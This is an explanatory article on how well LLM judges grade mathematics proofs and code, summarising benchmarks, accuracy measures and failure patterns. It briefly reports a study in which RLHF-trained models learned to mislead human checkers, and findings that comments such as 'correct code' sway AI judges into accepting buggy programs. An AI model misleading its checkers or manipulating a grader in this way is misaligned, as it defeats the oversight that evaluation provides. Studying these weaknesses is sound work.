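# Why LLM judges misgrade mathematics and code written by more capable models

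## What is an LLM judge, and how is its accuracy measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades answers written by another model, called the solver. The grade may be a mark out of ten or a preference for one answer over another. For mathematics and code, it is most often just "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use LLM judges to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, also describes judges that supply feedback during training or choose among several candidate answers. A judge's mistakes can therefore affect the models trained on its feedback as well as benchmark scores.

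### From chat to mathematics

Using LLMs as judges became popular in 2023, along with chatbots. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE counted how many words an output shared with a reference text, which works poorly when a question has many good answers. People can grade such answers, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as a substitute in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes on which answers were better from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two human voters.

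An LLM judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is a reasonable substitute for them when the aim is to learn what people like, but it inherits any flaws in their ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) points out that early studies validated LLM judges mainly by correlation with human scores, and that this proves little when the human scores are doubtful.

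We have good reason to doubt human judgments of mathematics and code, because an answer can be clear, well organised and wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that on hard problems human graders may favour the answer that seems more plausible, or is merely longer. Some votes on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' replies side by side, also seem arbitrary. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found more than 1,000 prompts there that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The replies often barely differed, yet users picked a winner 79% of the time.

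Training for human approval can make wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval, then asked people to check the output under a time limit. The models barely improved at their tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming. The programming checkers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

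Experts with more time do better, but the grading is slow. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), marking 200 model-written solutions to recent competition problems took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and found that they hesitated over Olympiad problems until they had reference solutions. Even then, the annotators disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions. The case for automatic grading is therefore stronger here than in chat, but results from chat are weak evidence of whether it works here.

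A high score on chat doesn't show that a judge can reliably recognise correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, which covers chat, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right and the other wrong. All 21 agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench between 79% and 85% of the time, but their scores on JudgeBench ranged from 65% to 96%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were less than one percentage point apart on MT-Bench and 30 points apart on JudgeBench. Only 98 of the 350 pairs are mathematics or coding, and the rest test knowledge and general reasoning, so these figures don't measure accuracy on mathematics and code specifically.

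### One grading call

A problem from ProcessBench shows what happens when a judge grades an answer. The task is to find the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solver, a small model from Alibaba, first subtracts 360° and correctly gets cos 208°. It then uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and gets cos 28°. The correct answer is 152.

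A script pastes the problem and the solution into a template that also holds the instructions. The templates from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues are typical. They put markers around the candidate answer and instruct the model to act as an impartial judge, explain briefly, and end with a verdict in a fixed format that the script can find. The judge then writes its reasoning. Ideally it tests the identity, finds that cos 208° is negative while cos 28° is positive, and ends with "incorrect". It may instead repeat the identity approvingly and end with "correct". The script then reads the verdict. Sometimes the judge reaches its length limit before giving one, so the experimenter also needs a rule for missing verdicts. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts each as half an acceptance and half a rejection.

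The judge's verdict is generated text, like the solution it grades. The judge doesn't run a program or check a derivation mechanically, and a second call on the same solution may return a different verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the judge grade each proof three times and reports how often all three verdicts match.

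### What the judge sees and what it must decide

The call above is single-answer judging. In pairwise judging, the template holds two answers and the judge picks the better one. Many judges favour either the first or the second position, so experimenters usually run each pair twice with the order swapped. If the judge picks a different answer after the swap, Tan and colleagues count it as a failure, whereas the MT-Bench team counted it as a tie. Rerunning a pair in the same order would not expose this bias. Norman and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeat runs while favouring one position about 69% of the time.

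A pairwise verdict only ranks one answer above another. The preferred answer may still be wrong, and if both are wrong, there is no right choice. A benchmark score is the share of a solver's answers that are correct, so the judge has to assess each answer without another to compare it with. High pairwise accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge can be trusted to grade a benchmark.

Judges also differ in how much of the answer they grade. Final-answer judging looks only at the result, here the solver's 28. Step-level judging marks every step or identifies the first faulty one, which in the cosine example is the third, where the false identity appears. The distinction matters more as problems get harder. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, human experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems (from GSM8K) and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level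 problems (from Omni-MATH). A proof has no final answer to look up, so judging it requires checking its steps.

Grading a solution step by step requires a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake, such as when a solver miscalculates *x* and then uses the wrong value correctly. ProcessBench avoids the question by asking only for the earliest error. Pandit and colleagues mark every step that depends on the mistake as wrong. They also use the step labels to grade the whole solution, which passes only if every step does.

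A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, by rejecting a flawed proof over a step that is correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests for this by checking the judge's explanation as well as its verdict. When the explanation also had to be correct, the share of invalid proofs that judges caught fell by 12.3 percentage points on average.

The last distinction is between reference-based and reference-free judging. In reference-based judging, the template includes a trusted answer or a worked solution. A judge given the answer 152 to the cosine problem only has to compare it with the solver's answer. In reference-free judging, the judge has to work out for itself what is correct. The 2023 MT-Bench paper adopted references after finding that GPT-4 misgraded mathematics. Reference-free judging is harder, but it is often the only option because new problems and open questions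 come without a trusted answer.

### Measuring accuracy

To measure a judge, researchers give it answers whose correctness they already know and count its verdicts. Two rates hold most of the information:

- The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Most papers call it the true positive rate (TPR) or sensitivity.
- The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Most papers call it the true negative rate (TNR) or specificity.

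Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, mixes the two in proportion to how many correct and wrong answers the test happens to contain. That can hide a useless judge. Suppose a solver produces 100 answers, of which 90 are correct, and the judge accepts everything. Its accuracy is 90%, although it has detected nothing. Balanced accuracy, the simple average of the two rates, exposes it:

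balanced accuracy = (correct acceptance rate + error detection rate) / 2 = (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%

That is what a coin toss would score. Cohen's kappa gets to the same conclusion by another route. It asks how far the agreement between judge and truth exceeds the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge assigned its verdicts at random in the same proportions. The accept-everything judge accepts 100% of answers and 90% are correct, so pₑ = 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is zero.

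Now compare a judge that does some work. It accepts 81 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong ones.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Catches 8 of 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Correct acceptance rate | 100% | 90% |
| Error detection rate | 0% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

The useless judge has the higher plain accuracy. Plain accuracy can mislead in practice too. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that looked for safety violations in a set where only 8.3% of responses contained one. The judge with the higher accuracy (90% against 85%) found 57% of the violations, while the other found 76%. Balanced accuracy ranked the second judge higher, at 81% against 75%. Plain accuracy is adequate for pairwise tests, where this problem mostly disappears because each pair contains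 one better and one worse answer.

Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa to measure judges. Norman and colleagues prefer it to raw agreement, and report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. On an evenly split two-way choice, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Collot and colleagues object that kappa was designed to compare two fallible raters, and that it can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. Their argument seems stronger for mathematics and code, where the correct verdicts in the test set are usually known.

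Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A judge that accepts every correct answer and half the wrong ones scores 75%, and so does a judge that rejects every wrong answer and half the correct ones. Anyone filtering proofs for publication would want the second, stricter judge, and would need to see both rates to identify it. Some papers instead report the harmonic mean of the two rates ("balanced F1"), which penalizes unequal rates more heavily and gives a judge that accepts everything a zero.

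Researchers use "false negative" in opposite ways. Zhou and colleagues use it for a correct answer that the judge rejects, while Naik and colleagues, and Sun (2026) in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, use it for a flawed proof that the judge accepts. The meaning depends on whether "positive" means that the answer is right or that the judge has found an error. Balanced accuracy is the same under either convention, but false negative rates from different papers may measure opposite errors. From here on, "false acceptance" means passing a wrong answer, and "false rejection" means failing a correct one.

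### When the solver is better than the judge

All these measures require someone to know which answers are correct, and in actual use nobody may know except perhaps the solver. A judge may still grade well if checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with factoring a large number, which is hard even though anyone can multiply the factors back together. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark on the idea that a model that cannot reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the same holds when one model judges another, judges will do worst on answers from solvers that are better at the task than they are, which are the answers people most need them to grade. Such a judge must decide whether each step it could not have produced is an insight or a mistake.

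## How much does accuracy fall on hard mathematics?

On Olympiad-level proofs, the weakest judges do little better than chance, while the best get most verdicts right, almost entirely because they catch more errors. The most detailed evidence comes from Hard2Verify, a benchmark that Pandit and colleagues at Salesforce released in October 2025 to test judges on solutions by the strongest models of the time.

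### Inside Hard2Verify

The team took 80 problems from recent competitions. Almost half come from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, and 12 come from the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem, without web search or a code interpreter. After removing badly structured answers, the team had 200 solutions. Of these, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, which usually ask for a proof, so a judge can't grade them by recalling a short answer.

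The team employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solutions, and each solution they marked went through three rounds of review after the first marking. Under the strict marking rules, a step failed if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or used a theorem without checking that its conditions held. Of the 1,860 steps, 1,080 passed and 780 failed. The published rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was four out of 72.

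The 29 judges consisted of 23 general language models and six reward models. They saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and had to mark each step right or wrong. These are the results for seven of them:

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 83.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 78.1% |
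| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 36% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 54.3% |

The first column changes little down the table, while the second falls sharply. Across all 23 language models, the correct acceptance rate ranged from 84% to 98%, and the error detection rate from 10% to 79%. Weak judges seem to fail here because they approve almost everything.

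GPT-4.1's results show how an average can hide this. It rejected only 19 of 1,080 correct steps, but it also caught only 110 of the 780 wrong ones, about one in seven. Its balanced accuracy of 56.2% is close to what a judge would get by guessing, although a guessing judge would reject half of the correct steps. Its balanced F1 of 24.7 reflects the missed errors much more clearly.

GPT-5 is a far better judge, but it still passed 166 of the 780 wrong steps, or about one in five.

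Judges do better on whole solutions, because a flawed solution often contains several wrong steps and the judge only has to flag one. GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, whereas GPT-4.1 rejected 32. But a single false alarm is enough to fail a correct solution, and GPT-5 failed six of the 42. Locating the flaw is harder. When Pandit and colleagues asked directly for the first wrong step, GPT-5 identified it in 63% of the flawed solutions, and Llama 3.3 70B in two of the 158.

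### How much of the fall is due to difficulty?

Hard2Verify has no easy problems, so measuring how much accuracy falls requires a second benchmark. The usual comparison is with ProcessBench, where problems range from grade-school to Olympiad level and the judge has to find only the first wrong step, if there is one.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that Alibaba trained to check steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, the best result in the comparison by Pandit and colleagues, but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B, used as an ordinary judge, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. These numbers are balanced F1 scores for locating an error, not accuracy. Chance is below 50 because a Hard2Verify solution has about nine steps on average, which makes guessing the right one much harder than guessing a yes-or-no verdict.

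The score of 37.3 combines two poor rates. The reward model found the first error in 28% of the flawed solutions and correctly cleared 56% of the sound ones. The 56% figure is uncertain because the published rates imply that it covers only 18 solutions. Pandit and colleagues had used 100 of the 200 solutions to tune the score below which a step counts as wrong.

Harder problems can't take all the blame for the drop of 41 points, because several other things changed between the benchmarks:

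- ProcessBench contains solutions by weak and middling models, while Hard2Verify uses three of the strongest of its time.
- Only about 10% of ProcessBench problems are open-ended, against 78.5% in Hard2Verify.
- Hard2Verify's annotators also failed steps that lacked sufficient justification.

Hard2Verify marks every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong. This difference in marking probably doesn't matter, because the task is only to find the first mistake, and marking later steps wrong can't change its position.

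Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the 41 points can't be divided among them. Some evidence suggests that the choice of solver matters. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 acted as judges in Hard2Verify, all three found errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, easiest to catch. The move to proofs may also hurt reward models in particular. According to Pandit and colleagues, such models estimate whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which an unjustified step in a proof can do.

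The comparison is therefore good evidence that judges with high ProcessBench scores don't grade proofs by frontier models as accurately, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of difficulty alone.

### Marking proofs out of seven

An IMO solution earns between 0 and 7 points, and a nearly complete proof with a small gap earns most of them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) tested whether LLM judges could reproduce such marks. Its dataset, IMO-GradingBench, contains 1,000 solutions to 30 IMO-style problems. Google's experimental models wrote the solutions while the company was preparing for the 2025 IMO, and human experts marked each one on the 0–7 scale.

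To reduce noise, the team sorted the marks into four classes: correct (7), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The classes are about equal in size, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Without reference solutions or marking guidelines, five judges chose the right class between 44.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 54.0% (OpenAI's o3) of the time. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 50.2%.

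These numbers look worse than the Hard2Verify results partly because judges had to make finer distinctions. Calling a perfect proof "almost correct" counts as much against a judge as calling it worthless. The average distance from the human mark, which reflects the size of each mistake, ranged from 18.4% of the scale for the gold-medal system to 30.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, or roughly 1.3 to 2.1 points out of seven. Even a perfect judge would have been off by 3.9%, because judges could award only 0, 1, 6 or 7. An average error of more than a point is tolerable when averaging over many proofs, but it is large for anyone who needs to know whether a particular proof is complete.

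### Different judges, same proofs

Pass rates for the same set of proofs can differ between judges by more than a little noise would explain. For *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level, had ten models attempt each one, and had three judges grade the results. OpenAI's o3 had a pass rate of 32.5% when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, 46.5% with DeepSeek-R1 and 63.5% with ByteDance's Doubao 1.6.

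Gemini passed 65 of o3's 200 proofs and Doubao passed 127. They therefore disagreed on at least 62 proofs, and one of them was wrong each time. Gemini was also the strictest judge for the other nine solvers, but all three judges ranked the six best solvers in the same order.

Gemini was probably the most accurate of the three judges. Guo and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 240 proofs and found a Matthews correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Where the two differed, Gemini tended to be too strict. It would fail a proof that correctly used an advanced theorem without proving it. The real pass rates may therefore be a little higher than Gemini's, but agreement this close makes Doubao's much higher rates unlikely. The team didn't run the same check on the other two judges. Most of these problems are well below Olympiad level, so judges can disagree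 widely even when the mathematics isn't very hard.

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of difficulty because it used one judge on three levels of the same subject. Five models answered 63 problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and links, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers using a reference solution. Its verdicts agreed with a human expert's at a kappa of 0.52 on basic definitions and 0.62 on tracing algorithms. Three experts graded the graduate-level proofs. GPT-4o's average kappa with them was 0.50, compared with 0.68 among the experts themselves.

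These results don't show accuracy falling steadily with difficulty, and the gap between the judge and the experts on proofs may not be stable. When the solvers were told to reason step by step, the judge's average agreement with the experts on proofs rose to 0.57, while agreement among the experts fell to 0.61. These figures come from only 11 proof problems, with 55 answers in each condition. GPT-4o also had the reference solution, so it probably avoided much of the work that grows with difficulty.

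The judge was too lenient on some proofs and too strict on others. It passed 27% of the proofs by Mistral Large 3, while the experts passed 12%. It passed none of the step-by-step proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which averaged more than 7,600 words, while the experts passed 18%.

Nader and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4o struggles to notice subtle errors in definitions. Their main example is a problem about even cycles, where two experts found that four models had invented or misstated a theorem. GPT-4o instead attributed the failures to an unsuitable method. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one problem and GPT-4o did reject the answers. Its wrong diagnosis would matter most if a solver were using the feedback to repair its proof.

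### Correct solutions that look wrong

Hard2Verify suggests that weak judges are too generous, but they can also be far too harsh. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) showed this with linear equations, which are simple enough for a program to check every step. For example, the usual way to solve 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 is to subtract 2x from both sides, then subtract 7, and end with x = −6. A less usual derivation first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, then reaches the same answer. Other indirect methods in the test included adding a term to both sides, or squaring both sides and then checking each candidate solution in the original equation.

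The judges were three fairly small open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. They accepted 92% to 98% of the correct derivations in the usual form, but wrongly rejected 76% to 85% of the correct derivations that took a detour. GPT-OSS 20B rejected valid detours about as often as flawed ones (76% and 72%), so its verdict on an unusual derivation was almost no guide to whether the derivation was correct.

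Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that the models partly judge a derivation by its resemblance to a familiar template. The result is not direct evidence about hard mathematics, and few solvers would double both sides of an equation for no reason. Still, GPT-OSS 20B was also a judge in Hard2Verify, where it accepted 90% of the correct Olympiad solutions. It did so at its highest reasoning setting, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, difficulty can't be the only thing that lowers the model's accuracy, because it accepted most correct Olympiad solutions but rejected most correct solutions to 4x + 7 = 2x − 5.

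The same problem seems to occur in harder material. In the study by Guo and colleagues, Gemini objected to advanced theorems. Luong and colleagues also built a separate automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it reference solutions and marking guidelines. They report that it sometimes marked down correct but unconventional proofs and sometimes missed high-level logical errors. Unconventional proofs are a particular worry when the solver is stronger than the judge, because a stronger solver is more likely to find a route that the judge doesn't recognise.

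### Where accuracy stood in 2026

The newest detailed figures come from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), which reused IMO-GradingBench to test models available in May 2026. The judges graded a sample of 200 proofs and had a reference solution for each. A proof passed if it earned at least 6 points out of 7, so small errors were allowed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%.

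Most of the proofs in the sample were failures, and a judge that failed everything would have scored 71.5%. The two rates are more informative, and it is possible to work them out from the agreement and F1 scores that Grayzel reports:

| Judge | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 53 of 57 (93%) | 118 of 143 (83%) | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 51 of 57 (89%) | 117 of 143 (82%) | 86% |

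Even with a correct solution to compare against, each of these judges passed more than one in six of the proofs that human experts had failed. Without a reference, GPT-5's balanced accuracy on whole solutions in Hard2Verify was 90%. The proofs and the pass marks differ, so these results don't show that judges have got worse. But in both, the best judges with published scores score somewhere in the high 80s on Olympiad proofs.

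Unreliable human marks may account for some of the remaining gap. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on this sample was 0.68, equal to the average agreement between experts on the graduate proofs in GTBench. The two figures come from different proofs and graders, so the match is at most weak evidence that judges are approaching the limit of what human marks can measure. Grayzel ran each of the two models only once. Stronger models have come out since, so the best judges of late 2026 probably do better, but it is unclear by how much.

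There is much less evidence for research mathematics. Sun assembled 21 research-level proofs that experts had definitively classed as valid or invalid, and a standard judge that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. With so few invalid proofs, the true error detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The invalid proofs that the judge missed presented false statements from an unfamiliar area in a rigorous-looking form. *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, also found that frontier models miss critical errors when they check advanced proofs.

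Better tests are being developed. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a paper by the developers of an open model family, describes MathErrataBench, a benchmark that measures how well models find errors in research papers. The developers argue that the easy way to build such a test is to plant errors in sound papers, but that this can produce mistakes no author would make. They also observe that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

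## How well do judges assess code?

The best judges of late 2026 grade short programs correctly about 97% of the time without running them. The evidence on harder programs is older and less encouraging. Weak judges of proofs approve almost everything, but judges of code err in both directions, and many reject programs that work.

### Reading a program without running it

A program is correct if it gives the right output for every input the task allows. To check this by reading, a judge has to work out what the specification requires, trace the variables' values line by line, and think of inputs that might break the program. The judging instructions in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) list much the same steps.

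The study opens with a Python program that should count the prime numbers up to 300. With clearer variable names, it looks like this:

```python
total = 0
for number in range(2, 301):
    for divisor in range(1, int(number ** 0.5) + 1):
        if number % divisor == 0:
            break
    else:
        total += 1
print(total)
```

The outer loop takes each number from 2 to 300, and the inner loop checks it for a divisor. If there is one, `break` ends the inner loop. Python runs the `else` block only when the inner loop finishes without a `break`, so the total should increase only for primes.

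On the first pass the number is 2. Its square root is about 1.41, which `int` rounds down to 1, so the only divisor to try is 1. Dividing 2 by 1 leaves no remainder, so the loop breaks and the total stays at 0. The same happens for every other number, because 1 divides everything. The program prints 0, but the correct answer is 62. Starting the inner loop at 2 would fix it.

Apart from one wrong digit, this is a standard test for primes, so a judge that recognises the pattern and skips the arithmetic could easily miss the mistake. Running the program would expose it at once.

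Unlike this program, most programs take input, and some bugs appear only on certain inputs. In another task from the study, the program must calculate how many power strips, each with A sockets, are needed to get at least B sockets from one wall socket. One submission works when B is at least as large as A, but when A is 4 and B is 3, it prints 0 instead of 1. To find the bug, a judge has to think of a case where B is smaller than A.

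### Comments that change the verdict

In the prime-counting example, the judge first rejects the program, then accepts it after someone adds a comment crediting a code expert. To measure how often this happens, Moon and colleagues took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. Each problem came with one correct and one wrong program, both by human contestants. The team then added comments, which have no effect on what a program does. These are the results for wrong Python programs:

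| Judge | Rejected with no comment | Rejected with a comment crediting an expert | Rejected with the comment "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 60.2% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 81.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.1% |

Crediting the code to an expert lowered GPT-4o's error detection rate by only 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points across the five languages, so the prime-counting example is not typical. Adding the words "correct code" lowered it by 9 to 12 points. Comments can also make a judge reject good programs. Comments that misdescribed what the code did lowered GPT-4o's correct acceptance rate by 22 to 27 points.

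The judge's written reasoning on the power-strip program suggests that it can detect a bug and still accept the code. Without a comment, the judge identified the wrong 0 and rejected the program. With the comment "correct code" at the top, it again worked out that the output should be 1 but accepted the program. With the comment crediting an expert, it worked out that the output should be 1 but missed the 0 in the code.

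Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and trace them through the program by reading the code before judging it. On Python programs without added comments, the share of incorrect programs it caught rose from 64% to 70%, but the share of correct programs it accepted fell from 80% to 64%. Added comments still shifted its verdicts. All of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

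### Choosing between two programs

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on harder problems. They started from 1,055 contest problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection that keeps adding new ones so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Several strong models answered each problem repeatedly, and the team used LiveCodeBench's tests to sort the answers into right and wrong. Pairing one of each gave 5,352 pairs across three tasks:

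- **Writing code:** the judge picks the program that solves the problem.
- **Repairing code:** the judge also sees a faulty program with its error message, and picks the repair that works.
- **Writing tests:** each answer is an input with its expected output, and the judge picks the one whose output is right.

The judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Type | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
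|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Non-reasoning | 58% | 66% | 53% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Non-reasoning, trained to judge | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the other models. Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a specialised judge almost nine times its size, on code writing and repair. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the wrong program nearly one time in five here, although it is almost perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs.

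Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy as a judge of code writing fell from 99% on easy pairs to 62% on hard ones. Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many leading judges got a pair wrong, so the low scores on hard pairs partly result from that definition. This makes the drop weaker evidence that difficulty causes judges to err.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Twelve judges averaged 79% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot, but its pairs also probably come from harder problems, because a problem could supply a pair only if the model got it right on some attempts and wrong on others. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

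Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer on all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order.

Jiang and colleagues also had judges score each program separately from 1 to 5, then counted the higher-scoring program as the judge's choice. QwQ-32B chose correctly in 46% of cases, chose wrongly in 7%, and gave both programs the same score in the other 47%. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 69%, compared with 77% when it saw both programs together. Pairwise judging is therefore more accurate, but much of the gap between 46% and 77% comes from ties.

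Judges did slightly better when they saw more of the solver's answer. The twelve judges averaged 69.3% accuracy on code without comments, 70.3% with comments, and 71.4% with the full answer, including any explanation around the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and did best with the code and comments alone. A gain of two points is modest given how easily a false comment misled judges in the study by Moon and colleagues.

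### Grading one program at a time

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The judge saw a task description and one function, and the team used tests to check whether the function was correct.

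GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but its balanced accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. In Java, it accepted 72% of the correct functions and 50% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 61%. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 55.5%.

The team examined a sample of errors from all eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge overlooked a bug, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. Another 32% arose because the judge couldn't see other code that the function depended on, and 27% because the description was ambiguous. Among false rejections, the most common cause (33%) was hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that weren't in the code or complained that a feature was missing when it was there.

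Crupi and colleagues then took functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they did, for example by replacing one kind of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. It also rejected at least 88% of versions with a planted bug, but that result is less impressive given how often it rejected harmless rewrites.

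The same model was better at rating written summaries of code. Its agreement with human raters on whether a summary covered what the code did was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python.

Several studies in 2026 found judges that were too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested five models on short Python programs and reported high false rejection rates, averaging 42% when the prompt asked only for a verdict. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models and found that incorrect labels explained part of the problem. For one of the three benchmarks, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, and many programs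 labeled correct had bugs.

The newer judges rejected 15% of the "correct" programs under the original labels and scoring. With corrected labels and some added Java programs, they falsely rejected 3.7% and falsely accepted 1.0%. These rates may be a little too low, because Farrag searched for hidden bugs mainly in programs that at least one judge had rejected. Bugs that every judge missed could remain among the programs labelled correct. Before that search, the false rejection rate was 10.6%.

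Poor labels can't explain all the false rejections, however. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It used 114 pairs of modules, each containing one correct and one faulty module, and simulation confirmed the labels. The judges saw one module at a time. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right 97% of the time, and 11 of the 12 judges missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

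Three of these judges also appeared in Hard2Verify, the benchmark of Olympiad-level proofs, where they made the opposite mistake:

| Judge | Correct proof steps accepted | Wrong proof steps caught | Correct modules accepted | Faulty modules caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 85% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 41% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 59% | 74% |

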